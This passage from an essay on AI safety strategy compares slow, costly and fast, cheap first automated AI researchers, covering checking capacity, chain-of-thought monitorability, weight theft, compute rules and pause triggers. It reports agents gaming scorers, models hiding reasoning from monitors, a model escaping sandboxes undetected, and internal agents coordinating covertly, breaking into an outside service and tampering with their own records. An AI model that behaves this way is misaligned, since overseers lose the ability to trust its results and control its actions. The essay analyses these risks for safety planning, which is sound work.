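slow: 2,000 × 0.05 × 2 = 200 researcher-years

fast: 20,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 250,000 researcher-years

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 24 months | 3 months |
| AI safety labour | 200 researcher-years | 250,000 researcher-years |
| Human checking time | 400 reviewer-years | 50 reviewer-years |
| Checking time for each year of AI work | 2 years | 24 minutes |

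In the slow case, the 200 people could do more safety research themselves than the AI does. In the fast case, they would have 24 minutes to check as much AI work as a human researcher does in a year.

How long checking takes determines which company produces more checked research. If a person needs one month to check a researcher-year of AI work, the slow company can check all 200 of its researcher-years, and the fast one can check 600 of its 250,000. If checking takes three months, each company can check 200. If it takes six months, the slow company can still check all 200, but the fast one can check only 100.

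The example understates the labour available for safety research in the slow case because it holds the workforce at 2,000 for two years. If the system's cost falls tenfold a year and the company runs proportionally more copies, the workforce reaches 200,000 by the end, and safety research gets about 4,300 researcher-years. But half of that arrives in the last three and a half months, when there is little time left to use it.

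### Larger shares and larger teams

The slow company can't close the gap in labour by giving safety a larger share of its AI workforce. Even if it assigned the whole workforce, it would get 4,000 researcher-years, while the fast company would get 50,000 from 1% of its own.

The gap is much smaller when researchers duplicate each other's work. The table applies the earlier formula, useful labour = speed × copies^p, to copies that work at human speed, and gives the result in years of work by a single researcher.

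| Parallelisation exponent (p) | Slow | Fast | Advantage of fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | 200 | 250,000 | 1,250 times |
| 0.7 | 50 | 4,000 | 79 times |
| 0.3 | 8 | 16 | 2 times |

With an exponent of 0.3 on the number of researchers, a million AI safety researchers working for three months achieve only twice as much as a hundred working for two years. Raising the safety share from 5% to 20% would increase useful labour by only about 50%, while doubling the number of months would double it.

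Faster copies would restore some of the fast case's advantage. If the 20 million researcher-equivalents were 400,000 copies running at 50 times human speed, the fast case would be 30 times ahead at the same exponent. But faster thinking doesn't shorten training runs, so someone testing whether a safety method still works after a full three-month run could do eight tests in a row in the slow case and only one in the fast case.

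### Would the owner spend scarce copies on safety?

In his Forethought essay, Ord favoured a costly start partly because it would let people study a human-level system before it transformed society. Such study takes money as well as time. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, researchers need about 30,000 runs. If each run lasts an hour and the system costs $360 an hour, a hundred times what agents cost on short tasks, the test costs about $11 million, which a frontier company can afford. At the $10,000 an hour in Ord's example, the test would cost $300 million, and the company would probably settle for far fewer runs. So his argument is convincing for a moderately expensive system but much less so for an extremely expensive one.

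Every copy of the system that works on safety is unavailable for capabilities research. Michael Dickens pointed out in *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* (2025) that AI companies already employ many human researchers, and that most of them work on capabilities. (Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.) He expects companies to divide their AI researchers in the same way, because the leading company will have a rival a few months behind it and will say that it can't risk slowing down.

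Companies could answer that today's systems are far from dangerous and that they will change their priorities when the danger is near. Dickens replies that a company with such a plan should prove it by putting safety first now.

One reader thought a constant 5% might be enough, since the safety workforce would become more capable as the problem became harder. Dickens thought this possible but unlikely. On LessWrong, another reader suggested that companies might fund alignment only as far as misbehaviour visibly holds back their capabilities work. A third was more hopeful, because customers will pay for a model that resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document the model reads.

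These incentives would get companies to fix failures that customers notice. They give companies little reason to work on failures that haven't appeared yet, such as a model that behaves well only while it is weak. Having few copies of the system makes this worse. A company with 120 copies that gives safety its usual 5% has six AI safety researchers, and it would gain most by having those six choose experiments for its capabilities teams. A slow start therefore makes it likely that people will study the system, but much less likely that it will do much safety research.

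### Nine copies of Claude on one problem

Some evidence now exists on what AI labour can do for safety. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described an experiment in which nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, researchers let a weak model teach a strong one and try to get the strong model to do better than its teacher. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

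PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the task of predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. The Claude agents then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments, and shared findings and code through a forum. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours.

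The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing power for experiments. If the two people each worked seven eight-hour days, their time would have cost about $17,000 at $150 an hour. So the agents did far better on a similar budget, though they worked seven times as many hours.

The 0.97 probably overstates the agents' ability, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so tune their methods to the test. They also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher altogether. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answers were correct. The team detected and disqualified these entries.

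The results on new tasks are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding model worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that the cause was their simple way of getting answers out of the model, and they tested only one idea.

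The experiment bears on two of the worked example's assumptions, those about checking and duplication. The researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. But the agents soon settled on a few similar approaches and made much less progress unless the team gave each one a different starting direction. A million copies would therefore need a great many starting directions to avoid duplicating work.

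### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

Anthropic had picked a problem that was unusually easy to automate. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) studied problems closer to ordinary safety work. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 devised ways to train a small model out of it. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. A monitor read the code first, and the agents never saw the test questions.

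In all ten cases, the agents' best method reduced the misbehaviour, both on the tests they had worked on and on one they hadn't. It also worked on larger models. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in tokens, and the people earned $150 an hour.

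But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The check for side effects was also loose, rejecting a method only if general ability fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the model somewhat worse at following instructions.

The most relevant test for a slow first system used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best set brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. If that result holds up, even a few copies of a slow first system could do useful safety work on their successors.

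A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods, usually an agent rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues say that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could manipulate the tests.

They also expect safety research to slow down as models improve. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, so each test of a fix would take days too. In the fast case, there would be time for only a few such tests in a row, even if many ran in parallel. Chips would also be scarce. A million AI safety researchers constantly using one chip each would need about as much computing power as OpenAI had in 2025.

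The scholarly version of the study has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The qualifier "well-characterized" matters because it excludes failures that nobody has yet learned to measure.

### Safety work that no test can score

Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computation we used earlier, explained in 2025 why some safety results are hard to evaluate. He sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, people check whether a score improved. In normal science, such as biology, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis predicts new results, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and disagreements last for generations.

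Capabilities research has many measures of progress that researchers can try to improve. Safety research has some, as the Claude experiments show, and much of the rest resembles normal science. But safety researchers also have to work out how a future system could go wrong, or whether reassuring experiments justify releasing it, and Carlsmith counts much of that work as conceptual. Mistakes in this work are also more serious. A company can restart a training run ruined by a bad idea, but it may not get another chance if a flawed argument leads it to release a dangerous system.

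People usually judge a result partly by where it came from. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing such a story. A superintelligence could easily invent one. So a reviewer may need to know a lot about the AI that wrote a safety argument before giving much weight to the argument's persuasiveness.

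Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. He would automate the experimental part of safety research first, then use that automated labour to find better ways of judging the conceptual part. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to arrive at those results. If they can, the same technique might help people judge safety arguments they couldn't have produced. He also warns that a company with AI good enough to do this work could still run out of time. Because the steps have to happen in order, the plan suits a period of 24 months much better than one of three months.

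Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that a plan like this can fail even if the AI has no hidden aims. Training rewards research that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss, including some that no person would think to look for. For instance, an AI might put a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

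Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which greatly reduces the value of a large workforce. If N results all have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth as much as this many independent ones:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.1 between results, 200 results provide about as much evidence as 9.6 independent ones, and 250,000 provide about as much as 10. The fast company's extra results would then add almost no evidence that a system is safe, but might make the company much more confident than it should be. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a danger even when every result is correct, because the people who assemble the evidence may treat it as more independent than it is.

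*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* is more pessimistic still. It compares people to a client who hires an expert without knowing what to ask for, a problem that a better expert doesn't solve. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* argues that people need only recognise progress on smaller parts of the problem and notice dangerous actions, such as an attempt to hack the servers. That seems achievable for the kind of work Claude did in the two experiments, but it's less clear who would recognise that the parts add up to a safe system.

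### Which kind of research will speed up first?

Jan Wehner forecasts in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research. He rated five areas of each on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is and how much the work depends on new insight. He then averaged his ratings with those of three chatbots and weighted the factors by importance. Capabilities research scored 6.45 out of 10 for how easily AI could speed it up, and safety research scored 5.21. Alignment theory came last, at 4.04.

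Wehner gave the most weight (2.5 each) to two factors, clarity of feedback and dependence on computing power. Capabilities research has much clearer feedback (7.5 against 3.4), but safety research depends less on computing power (8.1 against 4.5). Raising the weight on computing power to about 5.5 would make the two averages equal, so the forecast depends heavily on how scarce chips will be.

If chips are scarce, a fast workforce could favour safety research. With an exponent of 0.3 and copies that work at human speed, adding a million copies to the 200 people doing safety research today would multiply their useful labour by about 13. Adding 19 million copies to the 4,000 people in capabilities research would multiply labour there by a similar amount, but under the square-root rule progress would be only about 3.6 times as fast. In the slow case, neither field would speed up by more than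 about 13%.

But safety research also needs chips. In the LessWrong discussion of Dickens's essay, one reader quoted Anthropic researchers who had searched inside a model for the concepts it uses. They thought finding all of them would take much more computing power than training the model had. The multiple of 13 also measures only the amount of work done, whether or not anyone can check it, and Wehner expects safety research to fall behind mainly because of poor feedback.

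A reader of Wehner's post raised a different objection, that capabilities research would get slower feedback than it does now once AI can do most week-long tasks. To tell whether a new model is better, developers would have to test it on tasks that take at least a week, while many safety experiments could still use short tasks. Another reader pointed out that capabilities research has also depended on insight, as when researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Wehner agreed that his forecast would matter less if progress came from a new kind of AI.

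For language models, his ordering still seems more likely than not. Agents can already improve results on any task that can be scored, and capabilities research has more of these tasks than safety research does.

### A month now or a month later

Some people would give up time before automated researchers arrive to get more time afterwards. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 post, reconstructs this argument from OpenAI's public statements. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most tasks.) The argument is that a month during the takeoff is more useful for safety than a month before it, because once powerful systems exist, researchers can run experiments on them instead of guessing what they will be like, and governments can respond to something they can see.

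We can only guess how much more valuable a month during the takeoff is than a month now. One reader estimated that OpenAI's approach gives up six months now for three months during the takeoff, so a month then must be at least twice as valuable for the trade to break even. Another reader thought it was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make the trade a very good one. A third objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company that hurries might lose the early months without gaining any during the takeoff.

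A costly first system could be better for safety research. Suppose heavy spending on inference brings an automated researcher in 2028 instead of 2030, while the date at which such systems become cheap stays the same. Two years that would have come before the takeoff would then be part of it, and hardly any time would be lost. The system's own work would bring the date of cheap systems forward a little. Adding 2,000 researcher-equivalents to a staff of 4,000 would speed up algorithmic progress by about 6% to 15%, which shortens 24 months by one to three. More time would be lost if the company used copies of the system to choose everyone else's experiments.

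Byrnes thinks people should use the time before the takeoff and not try to shorten it. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), he accepts that researchers can do some safety work only at the very end, when they have the actual system. But he argues that this period will come anyway, and that bringing it forward is like having every safety researcher hibernate for several years and then go back to work.

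One critic replied that hardly anyone argues for hurrying in that form, and that the serious argument is that an earlier takeoff would be better, for example because fewer chips would be available to the new system. Byrnes answered that this requires knowing which shortage will hold back AI at each stage, which nobody can predict well. Another reader gave a different reason to hurry. If three companies lead and one cares mostly about safety, perhaps a third of automated research will go to safety, but that share might fall to an eighth if five more catch up first.

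Byrnes's stronger point is that some safety work takes years however many researchers do it. New concepts take time to develop, and people who find them counterintuitive take more time to accept them. Researchers also have to build, test and fix complicated tools. They might even discover that the whole approach to building AI is unsafe when it is too late to start again with a different one. AI labour could shorten some of this, especially the work on tools, but it can't do much to help people change their minds faster.

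Training reviewers also takes time. Suppose a company with 200 reviewers starts training 200 more on the day its first automated researcher starts work, and training takes a year. In the slow case, the company gets 600 reviewer-years instead of 400. In the fast case, the three months end before any of the new reviewers can help, so the company would have had to start training them at least nine months earlier.

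## Which precautions fit each picture, and how to plan before the answer is known

Outside reporting and agreed triggers for slowing down are worth having whether the first automated AI researcher is slow or fast, but if it is fast, they have to be ready before it arrives. Human review works much better in the slow picture. Protecting a model's weights (its parameters) is more urgent in the fast one, and rules tied to training compute work badly in both. Until we know which picture is right, it makes sense to start with the preparations that only help if the system is fast, because if it turns out to be slow, there will be time to make the others.

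### How much of the work people could read

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Simon Lermen estimates how much text people would have to supervise. He assumes 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second:

10,000 agents × 1,000 tokens × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10^12 tokens a day

A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week could read about 600 million words a week, or 86 million a day. That is roughly a ten-thousandth of what the agents write. If computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the number of agents grows at the same rate, the share they could read falls to about a millionth within four years.

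A thousand tokens a second is very fast, but even at 35 tokens a second, Epoch AI's minimum for serving users, the same people could read only about 1/300 of the output.

These figures don't favour either picture, because the same chips produce about the same amount of text whether they run many efficient researchers or a few wasteful ones. The pictures differ in how many finished results that text contains. The table assumes that a company uses 6% of OpenAI's 2025 capacity for running models, which could produce 600 billion tokens a day, and that each day of research ends in a 1,000-word report.

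| Tokens per researcher-day | Researchers | Share of all text that 1,000 people can read | Share of the reports they can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1.2 million | 0.02% | 7% |
| 100 times as many | 12,000 | 0.02% | all (140 readers are enough) |
| 10,000 times as many | 120 | 0.02% | all (two readers are enough) |

In the slow picture, a person can at least look at everything the system reports, but that doesn't show whether the reports are true. At 100 times the tokens, the full record behind a single day's research is 50 million tokens, and one person would need more than a year to read it.

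People will therefore depend on other AI systems to summarise the record or pick out the suspicious parts. Lermen points out that such a summary has to compress the text about ten-thousandfold, and that alignment research is still trying to produce a trustworthy automated overseer. He also expects people to stop checking carefully after the results have checked out a few times, and false alarms to make this worse. A slow period of two years would give that habit plenty of time to form.

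Companies can test whether they would notice an AI sabotaging their research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues suggest controlled experiments in which a company tells an AI to undermine a research project and counts how often its oversight catches the attempt. These experiments would also keep reviewers alert, but they don't show whether an AI would attempt sabotage without being told to.

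### Would a slow system be easy to read?

A company can record everything an automated AI researcher does and writes, which human employees would be unlikely to accept. If the first system gets its ability from very long written reasoning, this record should include its plans and the reasons for its decisions. This is a large part of why people hope a slow system would also be safer.

Recent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cast doubt on this hope. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

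The most relevant study measured how much models can work out without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested a wider range of tasks and found a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

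Forty minutes is short compared with a research project, so a system would still have to write a lot down to complete a month's work. But a researcher can decide a lot in 40 minutes, such as which experiment to drop or how to present an awkward result. The written record might show the outline of the project but leave out the reasons for the most important decisions.

Another of AISI's tests is more encouraging for the slow picture. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving certain things out of their written reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A slow system would write far more than that. However, the test covered only models explicitly told to leave things out, and it did not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

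Monitoring only a system's actions is a weak substitute for reading its reasoning. AISI placed models in simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, and used a monitor that had access only to their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

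Research at OpenAI helps explain why silent reasoning is improving. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report that better pre-training and certain design changes help models reason without writing out their steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning shows.

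This suggests that a slow system would be easier to read than a fast one of equal ability, since more of its ability would come from long written reasoning and less from a better base model. But this may change, because the company would spend the slow period trying to make the system cheaper, and the written reasoning accounts for most of the cost. Distillation could remove much of it. Lermen adds that an automated AI researcher seeking efficiency might adopt methods such as Coconut, which leave nothing for people to read. A monitor that reads this reasoning could work well when the system costs 100 times as much as a person and be nearly useless by the time the system costs the same as a person. A company that relies on such a monitor should test it again after every large cost reduction.

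### What a thief would get

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. Ord gave two reasons in his Forethought essay why this would matter less if companies scaled up inference and left training at about GPT-4's level. The thief would save only the cost of training a model of that size, which was falling about fourfold each year, and would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the cost of using the model on a large scale. By the same reasoning, open-weight models would become less useful and less dangerous.

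The effect on a thief's workforce is large. The table uses the earlier estimate that OpenAI's 480,000 H100s for running models could support 20 million researchers at 500,000 tokens a day each.

| Tokens per researcher-day | Researchers on 1,000 stolen or rented H100s | Researchers on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 42,000 | 4.2 million |
| 100 times as many | 420 | 42,000 |
| 10,000 times as many | 4 | 420 |

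High running costs protect a model from poor thieves much better than from rich ones. A criminal group with 1,000 chips gets an enormous research staff in the top row of the table but almost nothing in the bottom row. The reply to Ord is in the right-hand column. A wealthy state could find 100,000 chips, about a fifth of what OpenAI had for running models in 2025, and would have 42,000 automated researchers even at 100 times the tokens.

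This protection also weakens as the compute needed per task falls, because the thief keeps the weights. If better software cuts that compute by a factor of three each year, the 420 researchers become about 3,800 after two years. The thief would benefit from better programs for running models but not from all of the improvement, because many savings come from training a new model, which the thief would have to train or steal. In the slow picture, the methods that reduce the system's compute needs may be more worth stealing than the weights.

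The theft mostly gains the thief time. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A four-month gain would be a sixth of a 24-month slow period, but longer than the entire three months assumed for the fast case. A company that loses its lead in those three months no longer has its best justification for pausing to run checks.

Chan and colleagues also worry that an AI system could copy itself out and keep running elsewhere. If automated researchers need 100 times the tokens, each escaped copy would need more than two H100s, so a large group would be hard to hide. In the fast picture, a single H100 could run 42 copies. Chan and colleagues propose that certain tests and uses of automated researchers take place only on networks with no outside connection.

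Isolation has already failed once with ordinary agents. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that about 1,200 internal agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, had coordinated through a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own records. Better isolation is worth having in both pictures, and because secure data centers take a long time to build, work on it has to start before anyone knows which picture is right.

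### Rules that count training compute

Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order from 2023, since revoked, used 10^26. These thresholds are meant to cover the few models that might be dangerous and exempt the rest.

Training compute is no longer a reliable measure of danger when developers can scale up inference. In Ord's example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, which is below both limits, and then uses 10,000 times the inference. The result might perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Ord's rule of thumb gives about 6 × 10^26, which is still above both limits. Performance gains from extra inference eventually plateau, but developers keep finding ways to use more inference before reaching that point.

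A regulator could count inference too, but then whether a model falls under the rules would depend on how people use it. Ord also considers a lower limit for models that developers have trained to reason at length. He thinks this might work, but it would make the rules more complicated and less clear-cut.

Compute limits work no better in the fast picture. If software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in 15 months. If AI researchers then make software progress ten times as fast, the same fall takes six weeks, so a limit that covered the right models in January would fail to cover equally capable new ones by March.

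Counting the chips that run AI researchers would work better for a slow system. On the figures used above, 12,000 automated researchers need about 290 H100s in the fast picture and about 29,000 in the slow one, which uses 100 times the tokens. An inspector would find 29,000 chips hard to miss if they were in one place, but Ord notes that operators can spread inference over many sites much more easily than training, so inspecting only the largest data centers wouldn't be enough.

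Chan and colleagues suggest applying the strictest duties to companies whose systems are the best at AI research or pass a set level of ability at it. Such a rule covers the first automated AI researcher whether it is slow and costly or fast and cheap. But it replaces a number that companies can look up with a judgment about what a model can do, and companies will dispute that judgment.

### Reports from inside the companies

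A company will use its first automated AI researcher on its own work before anyone outside can try it. Ord wrote that if companies use inference mainly to train better models internally, outsiders may not know how capable the best ones are. He noted that the EU's compute limit required oversight only once a company deployed a model. Ministers and voters would have no chance to react to a costly early system, so the slow period could pass without most people knowing it had begun. Ord concluded that requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans would be very valuable.

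Chan and colleagues find that existing mandatory reporting rules either cover internal research use poorly or don't specify what companies must measure. California's law on frontier AI, for instance, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

The two pictures call for different reporting schedules. Over a slow period of 24 months, quarterly reports would give a government eight chances to notice a change. Over a fast period of three months, the only quarterly report would arrive at the end. An outside study started after the fast period began would hardly do better, since METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks.

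Chan and colleagues propose placing auditors or supervisors inside some companies, and compare them to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at power plants. An inspector who already knows the company could report within days. Inspectors cost more than a quarterly form, but the form is useless if the system is fast.

### Agreeing in advance when to slow down

The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. A slow first system makes waiting less dangerous, because people can study it while it is still scarce.

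Companies or governments can agree on a trigger in advance, deciding which measurement would justify slowing down, who takes it, and what happens next. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most such commitments remain voluntary. Anthropic already has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. People disagree about whether the company has crossed it, which is a good reason to settle beforehand what is measured and who judges the result.

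In the slow picture, the price of automated research would make a good trigger for precautions. If the system starts at 100 times human cost and the cost falls tenfold a year, a trigger set at ten times human cost goes off a year before the system becomes as cheap as people. A fast system starts cheap, so a price trigger would give no warning. The trigger would have to use earlier signs, such as the share of research that agents already do or the pace of software progress, which are harder to measure.

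A pause also helps more in the fast picture. Three extra months would double the three months available for checking, but would add only an eighth to a slow period of 24 months. A company that pauses in the fast picture also gives up more. If AI has made progress ten times as fast, stopping for three months means losing 30 months of progress at the old pace while rivals carry on, so few companies would pause alone.

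For this reason, Chan and colleagues want governments to develop tools for verifying agreements before any agreement exists. They warn that a badly written power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. That risk is a reason to write the rules early, while nobody yet knows which company they would hurt.

### Preparing for the world where the work matters most

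When two futures are possible, the obvious plan is to prepare for the likelier one. The leverage argument says that this can be a mistake:

1. Nobody knows which picture is right, so both deserve serious weight.
2. A given amount of preparation changes the outcome more in one picture than in the other.
3. The value of the preparation is its effect in each picture, weighted by how likely that picture is:

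   value = P(slow) × effect if slow + P(fast) × effect if fast

4. People should choose the work with the highest total value, even if most of that value comes from the less likely picture.

Suppose the slow picture is 70% likely. One project would reduce the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point if the system is slow and do nothing if it is fast. Another would reduce it by 4 points if the system is fast and do nothing if it is slow. On average, the first project reduces the chance of disaster by 0.7 points and the second by 1.2, so the second is the better choice even though it has a 70% chance of achieving nothing.

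The best reason to think early work has more effect in the fast picture is that nobody can do it later. In the slow picture, people will see a working system and have perhaps two years to respond. Safety work will then attract money and attention, and others would do much of what safety researchers do today if it were still undone. In the fast picture, people will have little to use except what others prepared beforehand.

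The reverse of the second premise could also be true. If a million automated researchers produce stronger systems within three months, work done beforehand may make little difference. If the 4 points in the example were 2, the project would be worth 0.6 points, and the slow picture would be the better one to prepare for. No one has data on these effects, whereas prices and token counts give at least some evidence of how likely each picture is. The argument therefore makes the decision depend less on numbers people can partly measure and more on numbers they have to guess, and they can easily guess in favour of work they already wanted to do.

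The formula also treats the probabilities as fixed, but some precautions change them. A rule that limits how quickly companies may cut the cost of automated research would make a slow period more likely as well as more useful.

Even someone who accepts every premise should split their effort between the two pictures, because the first researcher on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. If each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, the best way to split it is in proportion to probability times effect. With the original numbers, about 63% of the effort goes to the fast picture and 37% to the slow one.

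The ability to change course later seems to me a firmer reason to start with the fast picture than any guess about effects. People who prepare for a fast system and get a slow one can change their plans during the slow period, but people who prepare for a slow system and get a fast one don't have that chance.

### Where on the way up safety costs most

Making an AI system safe takes extra money or time, or lowers its performance. Writers on AI safety call this burden the safety tax. It probably changes as systems become more capable, so a company or government that can bear it for only a limited time should know when it will be highest.

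According to one argument, the tax peaks somewhat above human level. A system about as able as a person has few ways to cause a catastrophe. It would struggle to build up power or run a rival AI laboratory in secret, and a company watching for an internal AI pursuing its own aims would have a good chance of noticing it. Far beyond human level, the tax might fall again, because researchers and their AI systems would by then have worked out how to build minds that are safe by design. In between, systems would be dangerous while the methods for making them safe were still immature. AI might also have automated capabilities research by that stage but not safety research, which has fewer simple measures of success.

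If this is right, a slow first system gives people extra time while safety still requires fairly few resources. It doesn't necessarily give them more time when safety requires the most, which may happen only after automated researchers have become numerous. The slow period would be best spent preparing for that peak, for example by negotiating agreements that let companies devote a lot of resources to safety without losing to rivals that don't.

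The claim that the safety tax (the extra effort needed to make AI safe) is low near human level fits the slow picture much better than the fast one. A few thousand copies of a human-level system couldn't do much against the rest of the world, but in Karnofsky's scenario several hundred million copies overpower humanity by numbers alone, without superhuman intelligence. The claim that the tax will fall later is also a guess, since a new kind of AI could make the old safety methods useless just when people had come to rely on them.

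The two pictures also differ in how much a company could spend on safety before the system cost more than a human researcher. A slow system at $360 an hour saves $140 compared with a human at $500, and safety measures that added 40% to its cost would wipe out that saving. At $3.60 an hour, a company could spend a hundred times as much on safety as on running the system and still pay less than for a person. But the company will mostly compare its costs with those of rivals that run the same kind of system without the safety measures, so it may still choose not to pay for them even when it can afford to.

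### Forecasting what comes first

Lizka, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks people put too much effort into forecasting when advanced AI will arrive and too little into working out which AI changes will come first. Plans for advanced AI often assume it will appear in a world much like today's. If earlier systems have transformed the world by then, much of that preparation could be nearly worthless. People might wish they had instead planned for a sudden surge of political will or learned how to run large automated research projects.

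Lizka also thinks that influencing how these earlier systems change the world may be among the best ways to prepare for the more dangerous systems that follow. This resembles the leverage argument, but it compares stages of one future rather than different futures.

The fast picture is much less dangerous if AI that can reliably check research arrives before AI that can do all of it. If the automated researcher comes first, only people would be able to check its millions of results. The kind of AI also matters, because a cheap system of the sort Byrnes expects would make price triggers useless and might not reason in words at all, which would leave no written reasoning to read.

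Chan and colleagues give examples from outside AI research. AI that is good at biology could arrive before the safeguards against its misuse. AI forecasting tools might help governments anticipate attacks, but only if the tools arrive before the AI that makes the attacks easier.

Helpful tools that arrive early can also be misused. A reader of Lizka's post pointed out that a government with authoritarian leanings might be the first to get AI that greatly improves strategic thinking, and might use it to entrench itself without the public finding out. Lizka shares the worry and expects any forecast of the order in which AI capabilities arrive to be partly wrong. Still, a rough forecast seems better than assuming that nothing important will happen before the automated researcher arrives.

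### Measurements that would tell the pictures apart

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements of how automated AI research has become and the effects of that automation in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Seven would help distinguish a slow system from a fast one. The last two columns show what to expect under each picture.

| Measurement | If the system is slow | If the system is fast |
|---|---|---|
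| How a company divides its compute | A large share for AI researchers yields few finished projects | Even a small share yields many |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | High at first for the hardest parts of the job, then falling | Already low for nearly every part |
| Number of human researchers | About the same as before | Falling, or moving into checking |
| How researchers spend their time | Still designing and interpreting many experiments | Mostly directing and reviewing AI |
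| Computing's share of research spending | Rises because each AI project is expensive | Rises because AI replaces staff |
| AI's part in major decisions | Advice on a few important choices | A part in most choices |
| What AI may do without approval | Little, since people can approve each step | A lot, since they can't keep up |

Several rows are ambiguous by themselves. Computing's share of spending rises in both pictures, and the number of researchers might grow for a while, because people become more valuable while they do the last work that AI can't. The measurements are much more informative together. For example, heavy internal use of compute with an unchanged staff and few finished projects would suggest a slow system.

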